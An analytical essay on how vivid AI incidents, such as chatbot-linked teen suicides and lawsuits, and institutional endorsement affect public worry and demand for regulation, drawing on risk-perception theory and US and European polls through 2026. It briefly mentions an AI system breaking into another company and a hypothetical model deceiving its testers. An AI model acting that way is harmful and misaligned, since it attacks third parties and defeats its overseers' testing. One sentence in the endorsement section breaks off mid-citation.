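# How vivid incidents and institutional endorsement shape public attitudes toward AI risk

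## What counts as an incident, an endorsement and an attitude

Public attitudes toward AI risk are what ordinary people know, feel and want done about the harms AI may cause. Those harms range from a chatbot's bad medical advice to catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or that humans permanently lose control of it. Polling firms and academics in many countries measure these attitudes, but most of the evidence comes from the United States. The theories used to explain them are also mostly American, and they predate the technology.

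Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, journalists have reported deaths linked to chatbots, the use of AI in war, and an AI system breaking into another company. Over the same years, schools, employers and governments have bought AI tools, trained people to use them and in some places required them. One would expect the news to make people more worried about AI and daily use to make them less worried. If polls show no change in worry, both influences may be strong and cancel out, or neither may have much effect. To tell these explanations apart, we need to define what each influence consists of, which part of an opinion it could change, and how.

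### Incidents and endorsements

A vivid incident is a specific, emotionally striking event in which AI reportedly caused or helped cause harm. It has a date, a place and usually a victim, so forecasts of mass unemployment and open letters from worried scientists don't count. The definition relies on reports because public opinion responds to what people hear. If a family sues a company and blames its chatbot for their son's death, the case counts from the day it reaches the news, even if a court later clears the company.

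The boundary between vivid incidents and other events is a little blurry. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, use a broader term, "risk event", for any occurrence that makes a risk manifest and sends out signals about it. This includes routine releases from a plant and discoveries of pollution as well as accidents. If an AI company disclosed that its model had deceived testers, that would be a risk event but not a vivid incident, because there would be no victim. It might still alarm people who follow the subject closely. An AI system breaking into a company's computers is a borderline case, because that harm moves most readers less than the death of a child.

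Institutional endorsement means that a school, employer, government or professional body adopts, recommends or requires AI, and so signals that AI is acceptable. Pollsters can seldom assign endorsement a single date. A company might sign a contract in March, train a few teams in June, and take two years to make the tool part of everyday work. Normalization is the process by which a technology comes to seem ordinary through routine use and endorsement. Endorsement may lead to normalization, but finding out whether it has requires measuring attitudes, not just counting licenses sold.

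Endorsement combines a signal of approval, actual use and sometimes an order to use the system, though studies often treat it as a single thing. When a hospital announces that it has begun to use AI to read scans, it signals to patients and nurses, including many who will never use the system, that respectable people consider it fit for use. Approval and use can also occur separately. A student may use a chatbot every evening although the school forbids it, and an office worker may never open the assistant that her employer pays for. A call-center worker whose manager scores her on how often she consults the AI receives the signal and uses the system, but has no choice about using it.

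These parts may have opposite effects on worry. Kasperson and colleagues list familiarity, voluntariness and personal ability to influence a risk among the qualities that shape how people respond to it. Using AI makes it more familiar, which should lower worry, but being required to use it makes it involuntary, which should raise worry. A survey that compares people at firms with and without AI measures only the net effect, and the comparison is also affected by the possibility that people who like AI seek out firms that use it. To isolate the signal, a researcher has to vary who recommends AI while keeping everyone's actual use the same, which is possible in few workplaces.

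### The layers of an opinion

"Public opinion on AI" can mean several things, and one can change without the others. Awareness is whether a person has heard of something. General concern is overall worry about AI, which pollsters usually measure by asking whether people feel more concerned than excited. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds and affects their vote, which is separate from their opinion on it. The polling company Gallup has long measured it by asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Policy support is agreement with a stated rule or law, such as mandatory safety testing. Voting is what politicians watch most closely, and it is the hardest for any single issue to influence, since a voter chooses between candidates who differ on many things at once.

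Gun violence shows how an event can change one layer of an attitude and leave the others as they were. In *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), a post on the blog The Monkey Cage, the political scientist Danny Hayes describes how news organizations cover the issue intensely after a shooting, how coverage then declines unless new events keep journalists' attention, and how the public turns its concern elsewhere. Salience rises and falls, but nobody has to change their mind about gun law. A woman who favored background checks before the shooting can favor them just as much a week later and a year later. Only how much she thinks about them changes, and if the election comes in a quiet month, she votes as she would have anyway.

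The same could happen with AI, and because of the layers, the apparent effect would depend on the poll question. After a widely covered death, a poll on awareness might show a jump while a poll on mandatory testing showed no change, because support for testing was already too high to rise much. A newspaper could honestly report either result as the effect of the incident.

Opinions also differ in what they are about. A person may distrust one company's chatbot, distrust AI systems in general, or fear catastrophic risk in particular. Spillover is the spread of a judgment about one AI system to AI systems in general. Whether incidents cause spillover matters because a chatbot scandal could then change what people want done about AI as a whole, beyond losing one firm some customers.

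### How incidents might work on opinion

In the work described below, the theorists explained reactions to floods, reactors, riots and unfamiliar words, not AI, so the predictions for AI are extrapolations from their mechanisms.

The simplest mechanism is the availability heuristic, a shortcut by which people judge how common or likely something is from how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named it in *Availability* (1973) and tested it in ten studies. In the best known study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text contains about twice as many words with K third as with K first. But 105 of the 152 people thought first place was more likely for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that these letters appear first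 twice as often as third. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words like "ask" and "bake", and people took that ease as evidence of how common the words are.

People don't have to finish the search to be influenced by it, either. In another of the studies, subjects had seven seconds to guess how many words they could build in two minutes from a grid of nine letters. Across sixteen problems, the average guesses correlated at 0.96 with the number of words that people actually built. So people can sense how easily they could produce examples without producing any, and someone who answers a pollster's question in a few seconds is in roughly the same position.

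The theory predicts that someone who has just read about a death linked to a chatbot will think such deaths more likely, because an example comes easily to mind. The rise should be short. Tversky and Kahneman write of a "temporary rise" in the perceived chance of an accident after a driver passes an overturned car. But that remark and their example of a film about accidental nuclear war both appeal to the reader's own experience. Their experiments measured judgments about words, paths and committees, and did not time how long the effect of a striking event lasted, so the claim about duration is the least tested part of the theory as it applies to news.

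The theory also implies that the effect should be narrow. Tversky and Kahneman quote Robert Kates, who studied people managing land on flood plains and found that recent floods seemed to limit the size of the loss they worried about. If people treat AI the same way, a run of deaths linked to chatbots should raise worry about more such deaths but do little to raise worry about catastrophic risk, which has no precedent to remember. Incidents might still affect worry about catastrophic risk by making it easier to imagine. When an event seems unique, people judge its likelihood by trying to construct a story that leads to it, and one compelling story can make the event seem probable. An AI system that breaks into a company's network is a much better start to a story about losing control than a chatbot that fails a distressed teenager.

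Availability explains why people remember an accident but not why some accidents that kill nobody cause more alarm than others that kill dozens. Paul Slovic, a psychologist and co-author of Kasperson's, had by then spent years asking laypeople to rate hazards. In these ratings, the hazards differed mainly in two qualities. One was dread, the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable and could kill many people. The other was how unknown the hazard seemed, meaning new, hard to observe and poorly understood. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

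This research produced the idea of signal value, which is what an accident implies about future accidents. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of a train wreck, which may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory may cause great concern, because people take it to mean that nobody quite understands or controls the system and that worse may follow. The researchers' list of events with high signal value also includes events that are not accidents. When regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that managers are hiding the risks. When regulators say that a contaminant poses very low risk compared with other things, people may take this as proof that the regulators do not care about those who will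 be harmed.

On this account, the effect of an AI incident depends less on the number of victims than on whether the makers appear to understand what happened. The account also links incidents to endorsement, which the availability heuristic does not. AI is now closer to the reactor than to the train. If use and endorsement make it familiar, it should become more like the train, and the same incident should cause less alarm in 2030 than it did in 2025. This could in principle be tested by comparing reactions to similar incidents some years apart, though no two incidents are quite alike and the media change too.

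Kasperson and colleagues made signal value part of a broader framework, the social amplification of risk. A risk event sends out signals, which "stations" receive, strengthen or weaken, and pass on. The stations include scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and a person's own friends and co-workers. At each one, people filter the information, interpret it, attach values to it and check it against the views of those around them. A large volume of information, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation, and symbols with strong associations, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear power, all make amplification more likely. The effects then spread outward like ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. In one example of this spillover, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the cheese at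 first celebrated, but worldwide consumption then fell by over 25 percent, including consumption of the French cheese, which had not been recalled.

The process that amplifies public concern about a risk can also reduce it. Radon in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt were well-documented hazards that the American public of the 1980s took fairly calmly, and Kasperson and colleagues treat that calm as attenuation. An employer or a school district is a station in this process, and one that adopts AI and reassures its staff may weaken the signals that newspapers strengthen. Direct experience can raise or lower concern. Kasperson and colleagues suppose that driving reassures people about cars, while living through a tornado makes people more afraid of tornadoes. They also cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. If Weinberg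 was right, a school that endorses AI before a scandal has more influence on parents than one that tries to calm them afterward.

The scheme is useful for organizing research but weak as a source of predictions, because it fits a large reaction to a small accident and a small reaction to a large hazard equally well. Its inventors called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a full theory would ever forecast the public's response to a new risk. A finding that some AI incident caused an uproar does not confirm the scheme, because it would also have fitted a lack of public reaction. Only its specific claims could fail a test, such as the claim that open disagreement among AI experts adds to the worry an incident causes.

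Political scientists have also studied how events affect governments. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws public and political attention to a problem. John Kingdon, who introduced the term, argued that problems need a push before officials attend to them, and he counted disasters, powerful symbols and a policy maker's personal experience as pushes. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the idea to events that are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or suggestive of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. He called them *potential* focusing events. The word "potential" matters because researchers who counted only events that changed the agenda would always find that focusing events change it.

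Birkland writes that an event gives advocates of particular policies the rhetorical devices they need to make their arguments more effective. An event can therefore lead to a new law through people who already wanted it, without making the wider public more worried. For AI, this suggests that the consequences of an incident depend on whether someone has a bill drafted when it happens. It also suggests that polls could miss the most important effect. For example, legislators might pass a law on chatbots and children after a death that did not change the general level of concern.

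In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about American interest in the environment, Anthony Downs argued that domestic problems pass through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists but alarms only experts or interest groups. Then, often because of dramatic events, the public becomes alarmed about the problem and confident that society can soon solve it. In the third stage, people slowly realize what a solution would cost, including the sacrifice of arrangements that benefit millions. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. In the last stage, the problem receives little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

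Downs thought that institutions and programs created at the height of interest almost always persist, and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average afterward than one the public has never discovered. Later research supports his claim about institutions, at least for American federal agencies, whose activity in a field has tended to peak when public concern is highest or just after. Some political scientists add that demand for regulation falls once laws pass, which would be separate from the decline in attention and have a different cause.

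AI fits Downs's conditions for the cycle fairly well. He thought it applied to problems that harm a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that lack exciting qualities or have lost them. The families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots are a very small minority, while chatbots have many users and influential makers. Normalization would strengthen the third stage, since every additional person who relies on AI at work has something to lose from strict rules. The fit is poor in one respect. Downs supposed that conditions are usually at their worst before the public notices them, so interest peaks when the problem is already easing. But the use and capability of AI systems are still growing, and new incidents may arrive before attention to the last one has faded.

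Hayes adds that attention can fade because journalists find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus. An AI incident on which the two American parties agree might therefore drop out of the news sooner than one they fight over. If so, their agreement may be less likely to produce legislation than some people hope.

### How endorsement might work on opinion

The case for a slow, calming influence starts with Zajonc (1965), *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, which proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it. "Mere" exposure means only that the person can perceive the thing, and no reward or argument is necessary. The paper offered four kinds of evidence. Words with pleasant connotations are more frequent in the language than words with unpleasant ones. People gave nonsense words and made-up symbols better meanings after seeing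 them more often. The frequency of a word correlates with people's attitude toward whatever it stands for. Attitudes also improved when experimenters raised the number of exposures. The word-frequency evidence is ambiguous, because people may well talk more about what they already like, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

Simply Psychology's overview *Mere Exposure Effect in Psychology* describes the relation between exposure and liking as a curve that rises and then flattens, with the first few exposures much more powerful than later ones. If so, attitudes toward AI should soften mostly in someone's first weeks with a chatbot, and a survey that compares moderate with heavy users could find little difference even though the effect is real. The overview also reports that the effect is most likely where people have no negative attitude to begin with, and strongest where they are not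 aware of the exposure. Exposure would therefore improve attitudes more when AI is added unannounced to a search engine or a word processor than when an employer introduces it at a compulsory training day to staff who already resent it.

Mere exposure theory is hard to apply to AI because AI tools, unlike nonsense words, affect the people who encounter them. A tool may save someone an hour, invent a legal citation, or take over a part of their job they enjoyed, so their attitudes also reflect what they learn from good and bad results. Taken strictly, the hypothesis also implies that a news story about a chatbot death should make readers like chatbots slightly more, which hardly anyone would predict. Mere exposure is best seen as a small push toward acceptance when nothing else is influencing attitudes, and with AI much else is. The theory also concerns only liking, and a person can grow fond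 of a chatbot and still want the government to test it.

The other account of endorsement is based on source cues, the effect of a speaker's identity on whether people believe a message. Cues are central to the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), in which he argues that opinion flows largely from elites (politicians, officials, experts and journalists) to everyone else. His Receive-Accept-Sample model rests on four axioms. As the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* describes the first three, people who engage more with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People resist messages that conflict with their political predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. They also recall a consideration more readily the more recently they have thought about it. The final axiom is that people answer survey questions,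 in the wording of MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides, "by averaging across the considerations that are immediately salient or accessible to them."

Suppose a man answers a pollster by averaging the thoughts about AI that come to mind. He has two favorable thoughts, that it helps his daughter with algebra and that his firm relies on it, and two unfavorable ones, that he may lose his job to it and that it makes things up. Score each favorable thought +1 and each unfavorable one −1. If all four come to mind, the average is 0, and he says he is equally concerned and excited. A week after a death linked to a chatbot fills the news, he thinks of that too, so the average falls to −1/5 and he leans toward concern. Two months later the death no longer comes to mind and the average returns to 0. His answer has changed and changed back without his reconsidering anything. Endorsement would affect the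 average in the same way, but with different timing. An employer that sends weekly messages about AI keeps renewing a favorable thought, while news coverage renews an unfavorable one only as long as reporters have something to add.

Zaller's model also implies that endorsement should work best when elites agree. If officials, employers and experts all treat AI as acceptable, people who pay attention hear no contrary message, and support should rise most among them. If elites split along party lines, attentive people should follow their own side and the public should divide. AI is an odd case because some of the loudest warnings come from the people who build and sell it, so respondents may have trouble telling whether an AI executive is endorsing the technology or warning about it.

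How far the scheme stretches to schools and employers is uncertain, since Zaller built it for politics. He has also become more doubtful of its reach. In Zaller, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*|

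## National polls repeated over time, set against the dates of incidents

The most direct way to look for the effect of vivid incidents is to ask the public the same question year after year and see whether the answers change after an incident. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) extends the series to June 2026. The table shows the results alongside some of the best-known events that happened between surveys.

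| Pew's interviews | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | Events since the previous interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | (first reading) |
| Dec. 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (Nov. 2022) |
| July 31–Aug. 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, an open letter asks for a pause in AI training, and a Belgian newspaper reports a man's suicide after weeks of talk with a chatbot (all March 2023); AI scientists and executives sign a warning about human extinction (May 2023) |
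| Aug. 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | Robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice reach New Hampshire voters (Jan. 2024) |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | Megan Garcia sues the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son (Oct. 2024) |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his death (Aug. 2025); seven more lawsuits blame ChatGPT for suicides and delusions (Nov. 2025) |

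Concern in Pew's polls rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has stayed within a point of 51 percent since. The chatbot lawsuits had no visible effect. Concern was 51 percent two months before Garcia sued and 50 percent more than seven months afterward. Pew's latest interviews ended on June 28, 2026, so the polls don't cover any response to the AI system that broke into another company that July.

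### The jump of 2023

Most of the jump in concern seems to have come between February and August of 2023, which doesn't quite fit the common view that ChatGPT's release caused it. *AI in the Workplace* (Virtualization Review, 2023) points out that Pew's December 2022 interviews began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut. Concern was then only one point higher than the year before. In February 2023, Monmouth University released a poll, summarized the next day in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), in which 60 percent of Americans had heard of products like ChatGPT. Yet 41 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 9 percent expected more good than harm, much the same as in 2015. Monmouth's question differs from Pew's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

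Several events in those six months could have raised concern. Only the Belgian suicide was a vivid incident as defined earlier. The others were the release of a more capable product and public warnings from respected people in the field. Millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time during those months. Pew did not ask the question again until the end of July, so nobody can tell how much each of these contributed to the 14-point rise.

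Growing awareness alone does not explain the jump either. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 to 33 percent over the same eight months. But in December 2022 that group was less worried than people who had heard only a little (31 percent against 39 percent), so its growth should have lowered the national figure slightly. Concern rose because people at each level of awareness became more worried, by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and 19 points among those who had heard a little. What people were hearing about AI seems to have changed.

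After 2023, awareness of AI kept rising but concern did not. The share who had heard a lot about AI reached 40 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). If more AI news simply produced more worry, concern would have risen further.

### Whether two points are a change

Concern rose from 50 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026. Before attributing the rise to a year of bad news, we need to know whether it is larger than sampling error, the amount by which a poll can miss the true figure because pollsters interview only some of the population. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who give an answer and n is the number of respondents. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026, which gives a margin of 1.7 points when p is near one half. Pew's published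 margin is 1.8 points because weighting respondents to match the population reduces precision. The margin in 2025, with 5,023 respondents, was 1.6 points.

The margin for the difference between two polls is larger than the margin for either one:

√(1.8² + 1.6²) = 2.4 points

A two-point change is therefore too small to show that opinion changed. Even if opinion had stayed the same, two polls of these sizes would differ by two points or more about one time in ten. Rounding adds uncertainty, since 50 and 52 could stand for 50.4 and 51.6 or for 49.6 and 52.4. The 2023 rise was much larger. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) gives 11,004 respondents for December 2022, and Pew Research Center (2023) gives 11,201 for the following summer, each with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The margin for the difference is therefore 2.0 points, and the rise was seven times that.

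Pew's polls could show no clear change even if an incident had shifted opinion. If the lawsuits of 2025 had moved three percent of adults, about eight million people, into the "more concerned" group, two polls of these sizes would have had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the change. Pew's series can therefore rule out an effect as large as the one in 2023, but not a smaller one that would still matter politically.

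Two features of Pew's method make the trend more reliable than this arithmetic suggests. Pew draws each sample from a standing panel, so some of the same people answer in different years, which steadies the comparison. Only about 3 percent of the people Pew originally tries to recruit end up answering a given survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). The figure was also 3 percent in 2023, so any bias from the missing 97 percent probably distorts the level in a given year more than the change between years. The 2021 result is harder to compare with later ones because Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" that year and put a short definition before the question. The apparent stability between 2021 and 2022 could therefore hide a small rise.

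### Movement inside a flat average

The national figure has been steady since 2023 partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited was 42 percent in 2023, 39 percent in 2024, 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64 it fell every year, from 59 percent to 56, 52 and 47. The older group's share was therefore 17 points higher than the younger group's in 2023 but 8 points lower in 2026. Pew gives margins of error for age groups only on request, but a group of 500 people has a margin of nearly five points, so the rise among the young since 2024 is well beyond what chance would explain.

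Concern among people aged 30 to 49 rose slightly, from 47 percent in 2024 to 51 percent in 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell by nine points. Neither change looks like a response to the lawsuits. The best-known cases concerned teenagers, so one would expect them to frighten parents most, and many parents of teenagers are in their forties or early fifties.

These figures are also hard to reconcile with the normalization account, because most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, and they are the group whose worry has grown. Expected job losses are a more likely cause of the growing worry. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, and the share of all adults rose from 64 to 71 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56 to 70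 percent in under a year.

That seven-point rise in Pew's own jobs question, over the same two years in which its general question moved by one point, suggests that the general question can miss growing concern. The general question has only three answers, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2024 and is now very worried would give the same answer both times. This is a kind of ceiling effect, but it affects only people who have already chosen the most worried answer. An ordinary ceiling effect, in which almost everyone has chosen that answer, cannot explain the flat result because nearly half the public has yet to choose it.

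### Demand for regulation

Support for regulating AI has grown while general concern has stayed flat. YouGov regularly asks Americans whether each of several dozen industries should face more or less regulation. Between February 2023 and September 2024, YouGov (2024) found little change for most industries but a 15-point rise for AI, which overtook pharmaceuticals as the industry people most wanted to regulate further. In September 2024, 72 percent wanted more regulation of AI, including 49 percent who wanted much more (YouGov, *Regulation of Industries*, 2024), which implies a total of about 57 percent in February 2023. By March 2026 the total was 79 percent, with 59 percent choosing "much more" (YouGov, *Industry Regulation*, 2026).

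YouGov finished its 2024 interviews on September 12, more than a month before Garcia sued Character.AI in the first widely covered American lawsuit over a chatbot death. The biggest rise in demand for AI regulation that YouGov has recorded was complete by then, so that lawsuit and the ones that followed did not cause it.

They could have contributed to the smaller rise that followed, from 72 to 79 percent, but that rise is only slightly larger than the margin of error. YouGov showed each respondent only about half the industries, so roughly 1,130 people answered the AI question in 2024 and 620 in 2026, which makes the margin for the difference about five points. Over the same period, the share wanting more regulation also rose by an average of four points across eight other industries that YouGov asked about both times (firearms, pharmaceuticals, pornography, tobacco, health insurance, social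 media, health care, and oil and gas). For health insurance and social media it rose by nine points, more than for AI. A good part of the recent increase may therefore reflect a general mood in favor of regulation.

The share wanting "much more" regulation still rose unusually fast for AI, by ten points compared with an average of about three for the other eight, although it rose by twelve for health insurance. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who were not sure about AI fell from 14 to 8 percent, while the shares wanting no change or less regulation stayed at 8 and 5 percent. It seems that people who had been unsure came to favor more regulation, and that hardly anyone who had wanted no change or less regulation switched, but YouGov did not interview the same people twice.

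Navigator Research, a polling project whose advisers come mostly from progressive groups and unions, has a shorter, later series. In *Views of AI and data centers*, Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) reported that 60 percent of 1,000 registered voters wanted more regulation to limit AI's harm to society. The voters came from an opt-in online panel, and the margin of error was 3.1 points. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 66 percent. If the second sample was as large as the first, the margin of error for the difference is a little over four points, so the rise is probably real.

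Most of the increase came from Democrats, whose support went from 63 to 74 percent. Republicans went from 59 to 61 and independents from 52 to 56. An incident that simply alarmed everyone would probably have raised support more evenly. The pattern better fits Zaller's account, in which people who follow politics take their cues from their own side. By autumn 2026, President Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax". As recently as June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) had found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned, at 50 and 51 percent.

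The priority voters gave AI changed much more than policy support did. When Navigator asked voters to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7 percent included AI in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes, though far behind the cost of living at 61 percent. The July break-in, the tech leaders' calls to slow AI down and their September 29 meeting with Trump at the White House all fell within this period, and the monthly figures rose fastest around the calls and the meeting. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these events.

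Another pollster saw no movement on regulation just before this. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 68 percent of Americans interviewed between June 16 and July 19 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had found 65 percent in February and March, a difference within the margin of error. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was also steady, at 42 and then 39 percent. Over those four months, however, opposition to building data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, which shows that surveys of about 1,300 people can detect a real shift in opinion. This was the largest shift Annenberg has measured on any AI question, and it followed protests in dozens of states rather than a death or accident.

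### When the question matters more than the year

Differences between polls are often larger than the changes over time that researchers want to explain. YouGov found that 59 percent of respondents wanted the AI industry to be much more regulated, and less than two weeks later YouGov's *AI* (2026) put the figure at 48 percent. The earlier poll listed AI among two dozen other industries, while the later one asked about AI alone, after some questions about how much people trusted it. A researcher who mistook the two polls for one series would see an 11-point drop in the first days of April.

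The same problem affects the question of whether government has done too little. In June 2026, 68 percent of Annenberg's respondents said it had, compared with 45 percent in a poll of 2,585 registered voters for The Center Square, a news service. Much of that difference comes from people without a view. About a fifth of The Center Square's respondents chose none of the three substantive answers, compared with about 2 percent of Annenberg's. Among people who did choose one, the figures are roughly 69 percent for Annenberg and 56 percent for The Center Square, which still leaves a difference of about 13 points. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the whole field in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps.

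Americans lean negative about AI even when polls word the question differently. Our World in Data compared five American surveys in November 2026 and found more people negative than positive about AI in every one. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent good. The gap is much narrower than Pew's 52 percent concerned against 9 percent excited, but the ABC question had no middle answer. If both polls describe the same public, most people who tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited would call AI good for society when they have to choose.

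In the ABC poll, 73 percent of respondents rated AI hacking into secure computer systems a high risk, more than for any other danger they were asked about. Job losses came next at 65 percent, and human extinction was at 33 percent. The poll took place three months after an AI system broke into a company, but we can't tell whether the break-in raised concern about hacking, because there is no earlier answer to the same question. The figure may already have been 73 percent in June.

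### Britain and Europe

The few repeated polls from other countries fit the American pattern of slow growth in support for rules. In Britain, a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about six uses of AI in 2022/23 and again in 2024/25. Concern rose about all of them except driverless cars, according to NatCen, a social research organization. The largest increase, from 44 to 59 percent, was for AI that assesses people's eligibility for welfare. No notorious death or accident explains that increase. But this use involves an institution applying AI to people who have little choice, which is one of the conditions under which Kasperson and colleagues expected worry to grow.

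In the same British survey, the share of people who would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it rose from 62 to 72 percent, according to UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government's hands off approach, survey finds* (2025). ChatGPT came into wide use between the two rounds, so the rise is open to the same rival explanations as Pew's figures.

In January and February 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (2023) and its partners surveyed 9,350 people in ten European countries and 4,000 in the United States. They found that agreement that AI needs careful management had risen by 8 percent in the United States since 2018, and that more people in both Europe and the United States now agreed "totally". Because the survey took place within three months of ChatGPT's release, at least some of the growth in support for oversight probably predates both the chatbots and the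 incidents that people associate with them.

### Catching an event as it happens

Yearly polls are a poor way to measure the effect of one event because too much else happens between them. Political scientists get around this by using surveys that happened to be under way when something unexpected occurred. They compare people who answered in the days before the event with people who answered in the days after. Everyone answered the same questions within the same few weeks, so the wording is constant and other events had little time to affect the answers.

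The design depends on early and late respondents being alike, and often they are not. Pew's June 2026 survey ran for a week, with invitations on the first two days and reminders on the fourth and sixth. People who answer only after a reminder may be busier, or less interested in the subject, than those who answer at once. If an incident had become news on the fourth day, researchers would have had to separate its effect from the reminder's, usually by adjusting for age, education and other known differences. Splitting the 3,488 respondents in half would also reduce precision, giving each half a margin of error of about 2.5 points and the difference between them a margin of 3.6. Nobody appears to have published such a study of an AI incident yet.

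Continuous polling is the other solution. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that has questioned 11 Americans every day since April 18, 2024. Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, set it up because he expected incidents to move opinion at unpredictable times and wanted comparable data from before, during and after them. He recruits respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, so they are not a perfect cross-section of the country. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and Jones scores the answers from −3 to +3. By May 31, 2026 he had 8,551 answers. The average fell from 0.99 over the first thirty days to 0.46 over the last thirty, which is still slightly positive.

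Jones looked for a bend in the trend rather than spikes around particular incidents. He fitted two straight lines to the series and estimated the date where they met. The estimate was April 18, 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, which places the turn somewhere between mid-March and late May. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year before the turn and fell by about 0.98 points a year after it. No widely covered chatbot death became news in those weeks. Garcia's lawsuit came while support was rising, and the Raine family's came four months after the turn.

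Two straight lines can reveal a turn but not a brief spike, and the daily sample is probably too small to reveal one either. Jones's comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The average of 11 such answers has a margin of roughly ±1 point, so the daily line jumps around by chance. Comparing the week before an incident with the week after gives a margin of about half a point, which is as much as support fell over the full two years. Even a month on each side gives a margin of a quarter of a point. (The intervals that Jones prints for his thirty-day averages, about ±0.05, look too narrow for 330 answers that vary this much.) If an incident changed attitudes for only a few days, as the availability heuristic predicts, the change would be indistinguishable from noise.

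Jones invited people to explain their rating, and 5,965 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year, which matches Annenberg's finding about data centers. Support fell faster among younger respondents than among older ones, as in Pew's figures.

A larger version of the survey would be cheap. To detect a shift of a tenth of a point from one week to the next, Jones would need about 2,000 respondents a week instead of 77. He pays for the survey himself, at about 40 cents a respondent including fees, so the larger sample would cost around $800 a week.

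## Polls on chatbot-linked deaths and on AI in war

Pew's measure of general concern did not change after the chatbot lawsuits, but it asks about AI in daily life, which is much broader than what the lawsuits describe. People may have changed their minds only about chatbots that talk to distressed teenagers. Several pollsters have asked about that use directly. Others asked about military AI in the weeks around the start of the 2026 war on Iran, a second kind of vivid incident to compare with the chatbot cases.

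### The chatbot cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, where chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, they allege product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and claim that his death was a predictable result of deliberate design choices. The family says Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to depend on it, according to FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*.

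On September 16, 2025, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google and Character.AI were settling a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), notes that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025 and that The New York Times had documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots.

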